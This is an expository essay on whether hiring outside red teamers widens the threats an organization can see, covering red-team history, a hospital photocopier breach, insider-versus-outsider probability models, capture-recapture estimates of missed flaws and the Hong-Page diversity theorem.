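# Whether hiring red teamers from outside changes what threats an organization can see

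## Red teams, outsiders and threat models

A red team is a group that an organization asks to attack one of its systems or plans, or to argue against it, in order to find weaknesses. Armies use red teams to play the enemy in exercises. Companies use them to break into their own computer networks, and AI developers use them to draw dangerous or offensive output from their models. Organizations often recruit the members from outside, on the theory that people who built a system, or work beside its builders, stop noticing some of the ways it can fail. That theory combines several claims, about outsiders' unfamiliarity with the system, their different training, and their independence from management, and some of these could be true while others are false.

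A red team does not have to include outsiders. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a study by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, allows for members from inside or outside the organization. The board counted three kinds of group as red teams: stand-ins for an adversary, devil's advocates who criticize a plan, and advisory boards that offer independent judgment. In computer security, the term has a narrower meaning. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a red team as a group authorized to imitate an adversary's attack on an organization, in order to show what a successful attack would do and which defences work.

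Several activities overlap with red teaming. According to NIST's *penetration testing* entry, assessors in a penetration test work under set constraints and try to get around a system's security features, often by combining several small weaknesses. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a valid security flaw, so the organization does not choose its examiners or pay them by the hour. An audit checks an organization or product against a rule or standard, and the auditor may be an employee or come from another firm. An AI evaluation tests an AI model or its developer for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. Some evaluations are scored sets of fixed questions, while others are red-team attacks.

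### From war games to AI models

The "red" in "red team" comes from *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*). During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the US government, ran simulations in which red stood for the Soviet Union.

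The practice of appointing someone to disagree has a separate origin. Pope Sixtus V created the church office of *devil's advocate* in the late sixteenth century, according to *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, an article in a CIA publication. After the Arab attack of October 1973 surprised Israel, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to argue against prevailing assumptions, and US intelligence agencies tried to build their own devil's advocacy programme. The mock enemy and the official dissenter are now both called red teams, which is one reason people misunderstand each other when they discuss red teaming.

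Computer security adopted the practice of using a mock enemy. Majumdar and colleagues date the field's first red teams to the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators attack classified systems and report the weaknesses. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA formed a unit called Red Cell, and the US Army opened a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to question assumptions in their own side's plans.

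According to Majumdar and colleagues, few people in AI had heard of red teaming before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, unless they had worked in the military or in computer security. Within a year of the release, organizers at the hacker conference DEF CON had run the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. Majumdar and colleagues think the practice narrowed as it moved into AI, because most AI red teams look for flaws in a finished model and few ask whether the plan behind the product was sound. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point to a different loss in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, citing a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on red teaming in computer security. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none reported scanning the surrounding system or agreeing the terms of the exercise beforehand. None of the security papers described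 an attack on an AI component. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what confidential teams do, but the two groups seem to have been looking in different places while doing nominally the same job.

Training may affect the search even within one discipline. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 computer scientists who build or reuse collections of attack prompts for language models. Twenty treated red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. The other two, who had a background in language processing, treated it as detecting predefined kinds of bad output. Two people are weak evidence about the effect of training, and the interviews cannot show what people outside computer science, such as a nurse or a fraud investigator, would have looked for.

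### Threat models and coverage

A threat model is an organization's account of who or what could cause harm, how, and to what. US law requires hospitals to write something very similar. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) requires them and health insurers to document the "reasonably anticipated" threats to electronic patient data, along with the weaknesses each threat could exploit. Its guidance sorts threats into natural, human and environmental. A hospital's list might include a flood in the server room, a power failure, a gang that encrypts the records and demands a ransom, a clerk who emails a file to the wrong address, and a nurse who looks up a neighbour's test results.

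Coverage is the share of the real threats that a team has identified. Suppose that 20 real threats hang over the hospital's records and that its list contains 12 of them. Coverage is then 12 out of 20, or 60 percent. The hospital can count the 12, but it has no way to count the 20 directly, so any figure for coverage rests on an estimate. (Some of the practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed use the same word for how much of the space of possible prompts a test has tried. A team could try a great many prompts and still miss most of the threats.)

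The legal phrase also has a hole in it. A threat gets onto a list of anticipated threats only if somebody anticipates it.

### More of the same, or something new

Anyone who joins the hospital's effort can find more instances of a threat the staff have already listed, or a new kind of threat. If the list names two wards under "unattended computers left logged in", a tester who walks the building at night might find four more. That is useful, and someone at the hospital is already responsible for dealing with it. The tester might instead find a kind of threat that nobody had listed, which the hospital has no defence against and nobody is responsible for.

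Affinity Health Plan, a New York health insurer, learned of a gap in its security from a television news program. It had returned leased photocopiers containing hard drives, which store images of copied documents. CBS Evening News bought one of the machines for an investigative report, found medical information on the drive and told the insurer, according to the official account in *HHS settles with Affinity Health Plan in photocopier breach case* (2013). Hunton Privacy Blog's *HHS Settles with Affinity Health Plan over Photocopier Security Breach* (2013) describes material ranging from prescriptions to a cancer diagnosis. HHS estimated that the breach affected up to 344,579 people, and Affinity paid $1,215,780 to settle. Investigators found that the insurer had left the copier drives out of its risk analysis.

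This case shows that an outsider once saw a threat that insiders had missed, but it does not prove that insiders cannot see such threats. The journalists were already investigating copiers and brought a specific suspicion to a specific machine. Nobody recorded how many other insurers' technicians had wiped their copiers because one of them happened to know what was inside, since threats that staff catch in time do not make the news.

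Whether a finding is an instance or a new kind also depends on how finely an organization draws up its list. The copier would have been another instance if Affinity had listed "any machine that stores data and leaves the building", but a new kind if it had listed only "lost laptops". For this reason, computer security has long kept two catalogues, CVE for individual flaws in particular products and CWE for the general classes of weakness they belong to. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same division for AI, where a class of attack may have no known fix even though its instances can be blocked one at a time. A workable rule for the hospital is that a finding is an instance if the person responsible for some existing line on the list would have had to deal with it. The organization has to apply the rule to the list as it stood before the search, because in hindsight almost anything fits under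 some heading.

Insiders sometimes add new kinds too. Among its examples of successful red teaming, the Defense Science Board included war games that the US Naval War College ran between 1923 and 1935. These suggested that aircraft carriers could fight independently, at a time when navies thought of them as support for battleships. That was the Navy's own college revising the Navy's own picture of war. Nor does a new kind of threat always require new information. The board also praised a 1998 commission that studied the same data on ballistic missiles as the intelligence agencies had, considered other routes by which a country might build them, and reached different conclusions about the threat. (The praise needs some discounting. Donald Rumsfeld had chaired the commission, and by 2003 he was the Secretary of Defense whom the board was advising. Its evidence was also that the report had influenced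 the missile defence programme, which is a different matter from being right.)

Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red teaming, separates "vulnerability probes", such as attempts to break into a network, from "decision-support" red teaming, which challenges the thinking behind a plan. Probes will mostly find instances of known kinds of threat, though a good one can expose a missing category. In *Five Red Team Insights for Leaders and Practitioners*, Zenko gives his impression from talks with officials and executives that senior people readily accept scrutiny of their operations but resist scrutiny of their assumptions. If he is right, organizations will tend to commission work that finds more examples of the threats they already recognize and avoid work that would reveal new kinds.

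### Four ways to be an outsider

People use "outsider" for anyone who differs from the staff, but there are at least four relevant differences, and they can come apart:

- **Employer.** Whether the examiner works for the organization, and so has colleagues and a career there.
- **Professional background.** What the examiner has been trained to look for, and where.
- **Access.** How much of the system, its documents and its people the examiner can see.
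- **Source of pay.** Who pays the examiner, and whether that payer would welcome bad news.

A former hacker on a company's staff might be better at finding a kind of threat that nobody has listed than a consultant from an outside firm. Some security agencies have hired former hackers as full-time members of their security departments. Such a hire is an insider by employer, access and pay, but has a different background from the rest of the staff. A consultant is an outsider by employer, and perhaps by access, but one who took the same degree as the company's engineers, holds the same certificates and works through the same checklist may well search exactly where the staff have already searched.

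Military organizations have sometimes varied these properties on purpose. In the early 1990s a task force worried that the US missile defence programme was neglecting crude countermeasures of the kind a country without much technology might attempt. The programme's managers responded by setting up the Countermeasures Hands-On Program (CHOP). For each mission, CHOP gathered about half a dozen young officers and government civilians with recent engineering degrees. It deliberately chose people with no special knowledge of missile defence and gave them no classified information. They designed countermeasures using commercial electronics and standard machine tools, and often built them. Several worked in flight tests.

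| Examiner | Employer | Professional background | Access | Source of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former hacker on the payroll | Same as staff | Different | Same as staff | Same as staff |
| Consultant trained like the staff | Different | Same | Set by contract | A fee from the organization |
| CHOP team | US government | Engineers, but not missile defence specialists | No classified information | US government |
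| CBS journalists | Different | Different | One used copier | Their own employer |

How much access a red team should have depends on what the organization wants to learn. IEEE's *Penetration Testing* describes three levels of access. In a black-box test the tester knows only the identity of the target, in a white-box test the tester has the source code and network diagrams, and a grey-box test falls between them. Black-box testing resembles an attack by a stranger, while white-box testing allows a deeper search for logic errors that a stranger would struggle to find. The US Navy's programme for finding weaknesses in its missile submarines, which dates from the early 1970s, treated detailed access as vital, yet its members answered to a senior official outside the submarine programme's management. The missile defence agency instead limited the access of one team, made up entirely of British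 citizens, who worked from unclassified American sources and foreign ones and had no direct contact with the people running the system.

Independence, meaning an examiner's freedom from pressure by the people being examined, is a separate matter from whether the examiner comes from inside or outside the organization. The submarine team had a good deal of independence even though it worked for the same navy. An outside consultant who hopes for another contract next year may have little.

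A US military joint doctrine note, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, calls for red teams to be "organizationally, physically, and intellectually separate" from intelligence staff. A more recent proposal, in the US Army War College's *Maximize Your Returns*, is to train officers, sergeants and civilian experts from across an organization and call on them when a plan needs challenging. These people would already work for the organization, so the case for using them has to rest on their varied backgrounds and their training.

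### What to compare an outsider with

A list of new threats from an outside red teamer doesn't prove that the outsider was worth hiring, although the organization will usually conclude this and may be right. Almost anybody would have found something with another week of searching. Outsiders can also often search full time, while staff have other duties, so part of what looks like an outsider's greater skill may just be uninterrupted time.

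The fair comparison is therefore between an outsider and one more insider with the same time and freedom from other work. Suppose the hospital's staff have listed their 12 threats. An outsider spends a week on the problem and reports nine real threats, five of which the staff had missed. Another member of staff, given the same week, reports ten, four of them new. The outsider's findings overlap less with the existing list, as one would hope, but choosing the outsider over the insider gains one new threat, not the five it would seem to gain if no insider had been given the week.

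In symbols, let *S* be the set of real threats the staff have already found, *O* the set the outsider finds and *I* the set the additional insider finds. The outsider's advantage is the number of threats in *O* but not in *S*, minus the number in *I* but not in *S*:

$$|O \setminus S| - |I \setminus S|$$

An outsider can find fewer threats than an insider who already knows the system, since the outsider may spend the first three days learning where the servers are. The comparison should also count new kinds of threat separately. If both find the same number of threats at a hospital, but only the outsider's list includes the photocopiers, the outsider may have helped the hospital much more. Threats also need to be weighted by severity, or a long list of trivial faults will outrank a short list of serious ones.

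A test of this sort should change one property at a time and use several people on each side, since individual testers differ a good deal. CHOP's members lacked both specialist knowledge and classified information, and they had a workshop and a brief to build things. Any of these might explain their success. No team of missile defence specialists received the same problem, tools and time, so it is impossible to say how much of the result came from the recruits' unfamiliarity with the field. The Defense Science Board found it unclear whether the program had much effect on missile defence, even though it had produced countermeasures that worked in flight.

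## How to estimate the threats a team misses

The hospital cannot count the threats missing from its list, but it can estimate how many there are if it is prepared to make some assumptions about the people who searched. Suppose that tester *j* has probability $p_{ij}$ of finding flaw *i*, and that the testers work separately. The team misses the flaw only if every member misses it, so the chance that somebody finds it is

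$$1 - \prod_j (1 - p_{ij})$$

Adding up the team's chance of finding each flaw gives the number of flaws it can expect to find. Dividing that number by the total number of flaws gives the team's expected coverage.

### When an outsider is worth more than a fourth insider

Imagine a system with 100 flaws. Sixty are of type A, which staff know well, and 40 are of type B, which they rarely think of. An insider finds each type A flaw with probability 0.5 and each type B flaw with probability 0.05. For an outsider the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.3. Working alone, the insider can expect to find 32 flaws (30 + 2) and the outsider 24 (12 + 12). A manager who went by these scores would fill a team of four with insiders, and would get fewer flaws than any other mix would have found:

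| Team of four | Type A found | Type B found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 insiders | 56.3 | 7.4 | 63.7 |
| 3 insiders, 1 outsider | 54.0 | 16.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 insiders, 2 outsiders | 50.4 | 22.3 | 72.7 |
| 1 insider, 3 outsiders | 44.6 | 27.0 | 71.6 |
| 4 outsiders | 35.4 | 30.4 | 65.8 |

Three insiders between them leave about 7.5 type A flaws and 34.3 of type B. A fourth insider can expect to find 5.5 of these, and an outsider 11.8. (This is a simpler matter than the better-known Hong–Page model, in which the members of a group improve on one another's solutions.)

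The swap helps little, and can hurt, when the team is small or few of the flaws are type B. A team of one finds eight fewer flaws after the swap. A team of two finds only half a flaw more, because one insider leaves plenty of type A flaws for a second insider to find. If the system had 90 flaws of type A and 10 of type B, four insiders would find 86.2 and the mixed team 85.0. The two teams would find equal numbers if about 15 in every 100 flaws were type B.

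The outsider also has to be good enough at finding type B flaws. Replacing an insider with an outsider who found them with probability 0.1, twice the insider's rate, would still slightly reduce the number of flaws found, from 63.7 to 63.1. The original swap loses about 2.3 type A flaws and gains 8.6 of type B, so it is a mistake if a typical type A flaw does more than about four times as much harm as a typical type B flaw. To decide, the manager would need to know how many type B flaws there are, which is more or less what the outsider is hired to find out.

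### Why a second tester of the same kind adds less than expected

The average insider misses 68 percent of the flaws, and four insiders together miss 36 percent. Raising 0.68 to the fourth power gives only 21 percent. That estimate is too low because a flaw that one insider has missed is probably of type B, so the other three will probably miss it as well.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved a general version of this. Let $\theta_A(i)$ be the chance that a tester of kind A misses flaw *i*. Two testers of that kind both miss a randomly chosen flaw with probability

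$$E[\theta_A^2] = (E[\theta_A])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta_A)$$

The variance is never negative, so repeating the same method always does worse than simple multiplication suggests, unless every flaw is equally hard to find. For one tester of each kind, the covariance of $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ replaces the variance. It can be negative if the flaws that are hard for one kind are easy for the other. If two testers of kind A would do as well as two of kind B, one of each always does better than either pair. If one kind is clearly better, two testers of that kind may do better than the mixed pair.

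Littlewood and colleagues used data from an experiment on railway signalling software. Psychologists recruited 88 computer science students, gave them the same basic instruction, then trained half to check code by reading it and half to test it by running it. They planted eight faults, taken from real signalling work, in each of two programs. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained. Fifteen percent of the checkers missed one fault, compared with 94 percent of the testers. For another fault, the rates were 81 percent for checkers and 28 percent for testers.

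From these individual rates, two checkers would together miss 24.4 percent of the faults, two testers 30.6 percent, and one of each 18.9 percent. Adding a tester to a checker would therefore catch more faults than adding a second checker, even though checkers were better on average. Both groups were students from one discipline who differed in a short course of training and the method that went with it, which gives some support to the view that training matters more than employer. However, these figures are calculated, and no checker and tester were actually paired.

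### Estimating the total from the overlap

All of this assumes that somebody knows the probabilities. Biologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many animals live in a wood, and their solution is called capture–recapture. They catch $n_1$ animals, mark them, let them go, and later catch $n_2$. If *m* of the second catch carry marks, and marked animals are as common in the catch as in the wood, the total is

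$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

In a search for flaws, the first tester's findings correspond to the marked animals, and *m* is the number of flaws both testers found. At the hospital, six of the additional insider's ten threats were already among the staff's 12, which gives an estimate of 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Four of the outsider's nine were, which gives 12 × 9 / 4 = 27, so at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

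The system with 100 flaws shows where such errors come from. Putting the expected counts into the formula gives:

| Pair | Different flaws found | Found by both | Estimated total | Coverage the pair would infer | True coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two insiders | 48.9 | 15.1 | 68 | 72% | 49% |
| Insider and outsider | 49.4 | 6.6 | 116 | 42% | 49% |
| Two outsiders | 42.0 | 6.0 | 96 | 44% | 42% |

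Two insiders keep finding the same type A flaws and hardly any type B flaws, so their lists in effect estimate only the number of type A flaws. Because the lists overlap so much, an organization that relied on them would believe it had found almost three quarters of its flaws when it had found half.

An insider and an outsider are good at finding different flaws, so they find fewer of the same ones than two testers with the same average skill and no specialities would. The formula gives a higher estimate of undiscovered flaws when the overlap is smaller, so here the estimate is too high. The estimate from two outsiders is close to correct because they are about as likely to find one type of flaw as the other, not because they are outsiders.

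The estimate is also unstable when the overlap is small. If the insider and outsider happened to share three findings instead of 6.6, the estimate would be 256, and with ten it would be 77. A correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman, $(n_1+1)(n_2+1)/(m+1) - 1$, reduces the bias in small samples and still gives an answer when the overlap is zero, but it cannot make up for the lack of data.

False alarms also raise the estimate. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured this on the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis released that November. They treated a nearly complete index of which parts of the proof used which others as both the true total and the first "catch". The second catch was a simple text search, and 81.8 percent of its matches were genuine. The estimate was necessarily 1.22 times the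 true number, since 1/0.818 is 1.22. An outsider who reported eight imaginary flaws along with 24 real ones would raise the estimate in the example from 116 to 155. Somebody therefore has to check the findings before anyone counts the overlap.

### Trials with known defects

Researchers at Bell Labs were the first to apply capture–recapture to software inspections, in which several people read a document or program to look for defects. They did not know the true number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. This is a weak test if the inspectors tend to miss the same defects.

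*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested six ways of estimating how many defects a document contains. It used inspections by 25 software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, who had read requirements documents with between 15 and 29 known defects. For every possible team of two to six inspectors, it compared each estimate with the true count. The estimates were generally too low. No estimator was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors, and with three the best was typically 27 percent too low. For larger teams, the paper recommends a "jackknife" estimator, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

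These inspectors had not worked together or specialized in particular kinds of defect, so the trial mostly covers testers of the same kind. Its estimates were too low, as one would fear with such testers. The trial was a much weaker test of the upward bias that specialists cause. Briand and colleagues note that even their most elaborate model assumes a good inspector is better at finding every defect, so it leaves out people who are good at finding only one kind.

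A poor estimate may still be good enough for a decision. In *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (1999), El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated pairs of inspectors under 48 combinations of skill and difficulty, and tested whether the estimate would lead a manager to order a second inspection when one was needed. Chapman's formula did best, and better than the usual practice of never inspecting again. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models* used defects that arose naturally in a student project. Its estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, so an organization can't correct them by adding a fixed allowance. In *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues found that most of the work in the field evaluated the methods, and they asked for more experience of real use.

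### How little separate evaluators agree

The overlap in what people find can be low even when they do the same job with the same material. In *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998) gave four evaluators the same four videotapes of people using a computer system. Of the 93 problems the evaluators identified, only 20 percent were found by all four, and 46 percent were each found by only one evaluator. Agreement was better on severe problems, but 22 percent of those were still each found by only one evaluator.

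In *The evaluator effect*, Hertzum and Jacobsen went on to review eleven studies of three common evaluation methods. Evaluators of the same system reported different problems, whether they were novices or experienced and whether the system was simple or complex. Average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5 to 65 percent, according to MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*. Experienced evaluators also differed in a later study, *What you get is what you see* (2014), by Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen. Nine usability professionals watched the same moderated sessions, and each reported, on average, a third of the problems the group reported.

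Some of this disagreement may come from wording. Someone comparing lists can count one problem twice if two people described it very differently, or count two problems as one if the descriptions are too vague. In the NASA trial, two people had to go through the inspectors' lists and merge the duplicates. Usability problems are probably harder to match than software defects, since there is often no line of code to point to.

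These studies are another reason to compare an outsider with an additional insider. The two insiders in the example have identical skills but, by chance, share only 31 percent of what they find between them. If colleagues who watch the same videotape agree on a third of the problems, an outsider who agrees with staff on a third has not shown a different outlook. To show one, the outsider's overlap with staff would have to be clearly lower than the overlap between two staff members, using the same rules for matching.

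### One long-serving tester or several new ones

A tester who stays with a system for years gets diminishing returns, and Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, worked out how quickly. Suppose a random test triggers flaw *i* with probability $E_i$, and that programmers fix each flaw as soon as a test reveals it. The flaw survives *t* tests with probability of about $e^{-E_i t}$, so the chance that the next test fails is

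$$E(t) = \sum_i E_i e^{-E_i t}$$

With a single flaw, this falls exponentially. A large system has many flaws, some of which almost any test would trigger and others that need a rare combination of events. After *t* tests the easy ones have gone and the very rare ones hardly ever show up, so most failures come from flaws with $E_i$ near $1/t$. As testing continues, a rarer set takes over. Brady and colleagues show that over a wide range the sum falls only as

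$$E(t) \approx \frac{k}{t}$$

where *k* is a constant that depends on the system and on how much of it the tests reach. This matches what an engineer named Adams had measured in the bug records of IBM's mainframe operating systems. Halving the failure rate takes twice as many tests in total, and the number of flaws removed grows only with the logarithm of *t*.

If *k* is 10, a tester who has already run 1,000 tests will remove about seven flaws with the next 1,000 and four with the 1,000 after that. A newcomer with the same *k* who works on a different part of the system would remove about 24 flaws between their 100th and 1,100th tests. But a newcomer who runs the same sort of tests on the same part would remove only about seven with 1,000 tests, just as the first tester would by continuing. In this model, a newcomer improves on the existing tester only by running different tests.

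The "Murphy's law" of the title is the result that testing removes the smallest number of flaws consistent with the tests the system has passed, so flaws outside the tester's area of focus remain. A long run without failures is therefore weak evidence of how the system will perform when customers or attackers use it differently. Brady and colleagues add that, in their experience of software development, important bugs often turn up quite quickly when one tester passes a "tested" program to another. This evidence is anecdotal, and the IBM records support the shape of the curve but don't show how a change of tester affects it.

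They also recommend that different testers work in parallel, because each will then find bugs more often than if they took turns. A bug bounty is an extreme case of parallel testing. Some of those bugs will be duplicates, and according to the coverage formula, the order in which testers work doesn't change how many different flaws they find. But parallel work saves time and preserves the overlap between testers' findings. If programmers fix everything the first tester finds before the second begins, the second can't find any of the same flaws, which leaves no overlap to use in the estimate.

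The model holds each $E_i$ fixed, which underrates long-serving testers, because people learn a system as they work on it and can change how they search. *Let a Thousand Flowers Bloom* (Groce, 2021) describes a way to get more varied tests from a single automated tool. For example, a program might store items in a pile and fail when the pile exceeds 64. Tests that add, remove and clear items at random almost never build a pile that high. If the tool tosses a coin for each command before each test to decide whether to use it, one test in eight will add items but never remove or clear them, and many of those will reach the fault. A human tester could presumably do something similar by giving up a favourite technique for a week.

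A related measure puts an upper limit on the chance that the next user meets an undiscovered defect, without estimating the total. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) count how many reports from a trial release concern a defect that only one user reported. If 10 out of 200 reports do, the chance is, on average, no more than 5 percent. The limit applies to people who use the software in the same way as those who sent the reports.

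Loosely applying the same arithmetic to the four insiders shows how much that condition matters. About 17 percent of their reports would concern a flaw that only one of them had found. About 11 percent of a fifth insider's findings would be new, which is well below the bound, compared with 44 percent of an outsider's.

### Threats that no tester would recognize

Now suppose the system has another 50 flaws, of type C, that neither an insider nor an outsider would recognize even when looking at them. Everyone's chance of reporting one is zero, so the lists and their overlaps stay the same, and two insiders still estimate a total of 68 when the true number is 150. The more elaborate estimators do no better, because they extrapolate from flaws that at least one person has found.

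The volunteers who tidied up the Riemann proof followed a rule that they could delete a part if no other file used it. Takamatsu and colleagues found that 96.5 percent of the parts that met this test were in use within their own file, where the rule did not require anyone to look. One deletion broke the program, and a volunteer had to restore six of the eight deleted parts. Reweighting the uses in other files could not have revealed the uses within the same file.

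Trials with a "known" number of defects have a milder version of the problem. The known defects in the NASA documents were those somebody had noticed, either while writing the documents or later in development, so the count left out any defect that nobody ever noticed. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a comparison by the security company Snyk, used the findings of Snyk's own scanner as its reference list, so the scanner scored 100 percent in every category. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 found every SQL injection flaw on that list and none of the insecure-transport flaws.

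People can come across a threat without recognizing it. A clerk can use a photocopier every day without thinking of it as something that stores patient records. Someone who does think of it that way has some chance of reporting the threat, which is the best reason to look for testers with unusual backgrounds. But the hospital cannot tell from its existing reports which background it needs, because type C flaws do not appear in them.

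## Whether a varied team beats a more skilled one

An organization that cannot tell which background it needs might recruit people who differ from one another. Hong and Page (2004) made the best-known argument for this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They imagined an organization that tests 1,000 applicants for work on a hard problem and can hire either 20 of the highest scorers or 20 applicants picked at random. They used a computer model and a theorem to argue that the random 20 can do better, and summed this up as "diversity trumps ability".

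They used "diversity" to mean differences in how people represent a problem and search for answers, which many later writers call cognitive diversity. They treated differences in race, sex or age as a separate matter, and warned that groups with those differences often have more conflict and less trust. Others have applied the result more freely. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) reports that it has been used to argue for a diversity requirement at UCLA and in a brief to the US Supreme Court about the armed forces.

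### The model

Hong and Page put 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each point represents a possible solution, such as an engine design, and its value represents how good that solution is. The "agents" that search the circle are simple programs. Each has three different whole numbers between 1 and 12, in a fixed order, which makes 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible agents.

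An agent with the numbers (1, 4, 11) first looks one point ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then looks four points ahead of its current position, then 11, then one again, and so on, moving each time it finds a higher value. It stops when none of its three jumps leads to a higher value. Its score is the average value of the points where it stops, across all 2,000 starting points.

A group works as a relay. The first agent searches until it is stuck, the second starts from that point, and the turn keeps passing round until no agent can improve on the current point. Hong and Page scored every agent alone, then formed one group from the highest scorers and another from agents drawn at random. These are the groups' average scores over 50 trials:

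| Group size and longest jump | Best agents | Random agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, jumps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 agents, jumps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 agents, jumps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

In a typical run, the best agent scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3. The random group's advantage of about two points was large compared with that gap, but the agents differed very little in skill. A manager choosing between an experienced penetration tester and a new graduate usually faces a much larger difference.

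### A search small enough to do by hand

Imagine a ring of only eight points, and agents with two jumps each, chosen from 1, 2 and 3. There are six such agents.

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 40 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 10 | 90 | 60 | 100 |

Start agent (1, 3) at point 2, which is worth 20. One step ahead is point 3, worth 30, so it moves there. Three steps further on is point 6, worth 90, and it moves again. From point 6, one step leads to a value of 60, and three steps lead round the ring to point 1, worth 40. The agent is stuck at 90. Doing the same from all eight points gives each agent's score:

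| Agents | Average when working alone |
|---|---|
| (1, 3) and (3, 1) | 96.25 each |
| (1, 2) and (2, 1) | 92.5 each |
| (2, 3) and (3, 2) | 85 each |

The two best agents have the same jumps in the opposite order. Wherever one gets stuck, the other is stuck too, so as a pair they still average 96.25. One of the 92.5 agents and one of the 85 agents have all three jumps between them. Point 8 is the only point from which none of the three leads higher, so this pair reaches 100 from every start. Twelve of the 15 possible pairs have all three jumps, so a pair drawn at random averages 98.25, two points better than the pair of top scorers.

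The best agents on the big circle also resemble one another. On one landscape that Grim and colleagues generated, the nine best agents all used the numbers 4 and 12, and together they used only five of the 12 possible numbers. Nine random agents would use about 11. Top scorers on one test tend to be good at it for the same reason, and Hong and Page argue that they become more alike as the pool of candidates grows. This should be a bigger concern for a bug bounty that invites its top ten out of several thousand people than for a hospital with six applicants.

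### What the theorem guarantees

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the simulation. It has four stated conditions:

- An agent never makes a solution worse, and running the same agent again changes nothing.
- No agent finds the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, at least one agent will move on from it.
- One agent has a higher average score than any other.

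If these hold, then with probability 1 there are numbers $N_1$ and $N$, with $N_1 < N$, such that $N_1$ agents drawn at random outperform the best $N_1$ agents from a separate draw of $N$.

The proof has two steps. Suppose there are $|X|$ possible solutions, and the rarest kind of agent turns up with probability $m$ on each draw. The chance that $n$ randomly drawn agents all get stuck at the same inferior solution is at most

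$$(|X| - 1)(1 - m)^n$$

which shrinks towards zero as the group grows, so a large enough random group finds the best solution. Meanwhile, if $N$ is large enough, the best $N_1$ agents are all copies of the single best one, and copies get stuck wherever the original does.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), illustrated the theorem with a die. Each face stands for one of six kinds of agent, with number 1 the best. Fifty throws almost certainly produce a group that includes all six kinds. Keeping the best 50 agents from 10,000 throws produces 50 copies of number 1. The first group wins because it includes the best agent and every agent that can help it. Thompson called the theorem trivial and pointed out that an employer with six applicants cannot hire 50 of them.

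Thompson also showed that the theorem was false as Hong and Page had stated it. If two solutions are equally good, agents can satisfy the third condition by moving back and forth between them without improving anything. This is easily fixed by assuming that no two solutions have the same value, and Grim and colleagues note that Page had already added a sufficient assumption in a 2007 book. They also cite a reply by Daniel Kuehn for the view that Thompson's other objections do little to undermine political theorists' use of the result. That may be so if the theorists claim only that a varied group can outperform a more skilled one, but the theorem gives an employer no reason to think that a particular team of ten will.

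Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, drew stranger consequences from the theorem. A large enough random group will always reach the best solution, with every member in agreement, and will always include the best agent. Adding copies of an agent doesn't help, so 100 copies of the mathematician Terence Tao would solve no more than a single copy would. Hong and Page had accepted part of this, describing the identical top agents as a side effect of assuming a finite number of solutions. They said that in a more general version the top agents are merely similar.

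Another of Romaniega's corrections concerns the fourth condition. Hong and Page thought there must be a single best agent if all the solutions have different values and every starting point is equally likely. The ring of eight points is a counterexample, because its values are all different and two agents tie for first place. If tied agents happen to help each other, there may be no group that beats them.

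But one example from Romaniega, a critic of Hong and Page, supports their basic idea. It has four solutions, worth ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. The best agent averages ¾, and two weaker agents average 11/16 each. By passing a solution between them, the weaker agents can improve it from ¼ to ½ and from ½ to ¾, so they end at ¾ from each of the three lower starts. Together they average 13/16, which is better than the best agent or any number of its copies. Romaniega is therefore wrong to say that a group without the best agent cannot outperform it.

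### Variety or randomness

Most of the case rests on the simulation, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. Thompson pointed out that, with jumps of up to 20, every agent gets stuck at the second-highest of the 2,000 points unless the highest point lies within the next 20. The chance of that is about 1 in 100, so the theorem's third condition nearly always fails.

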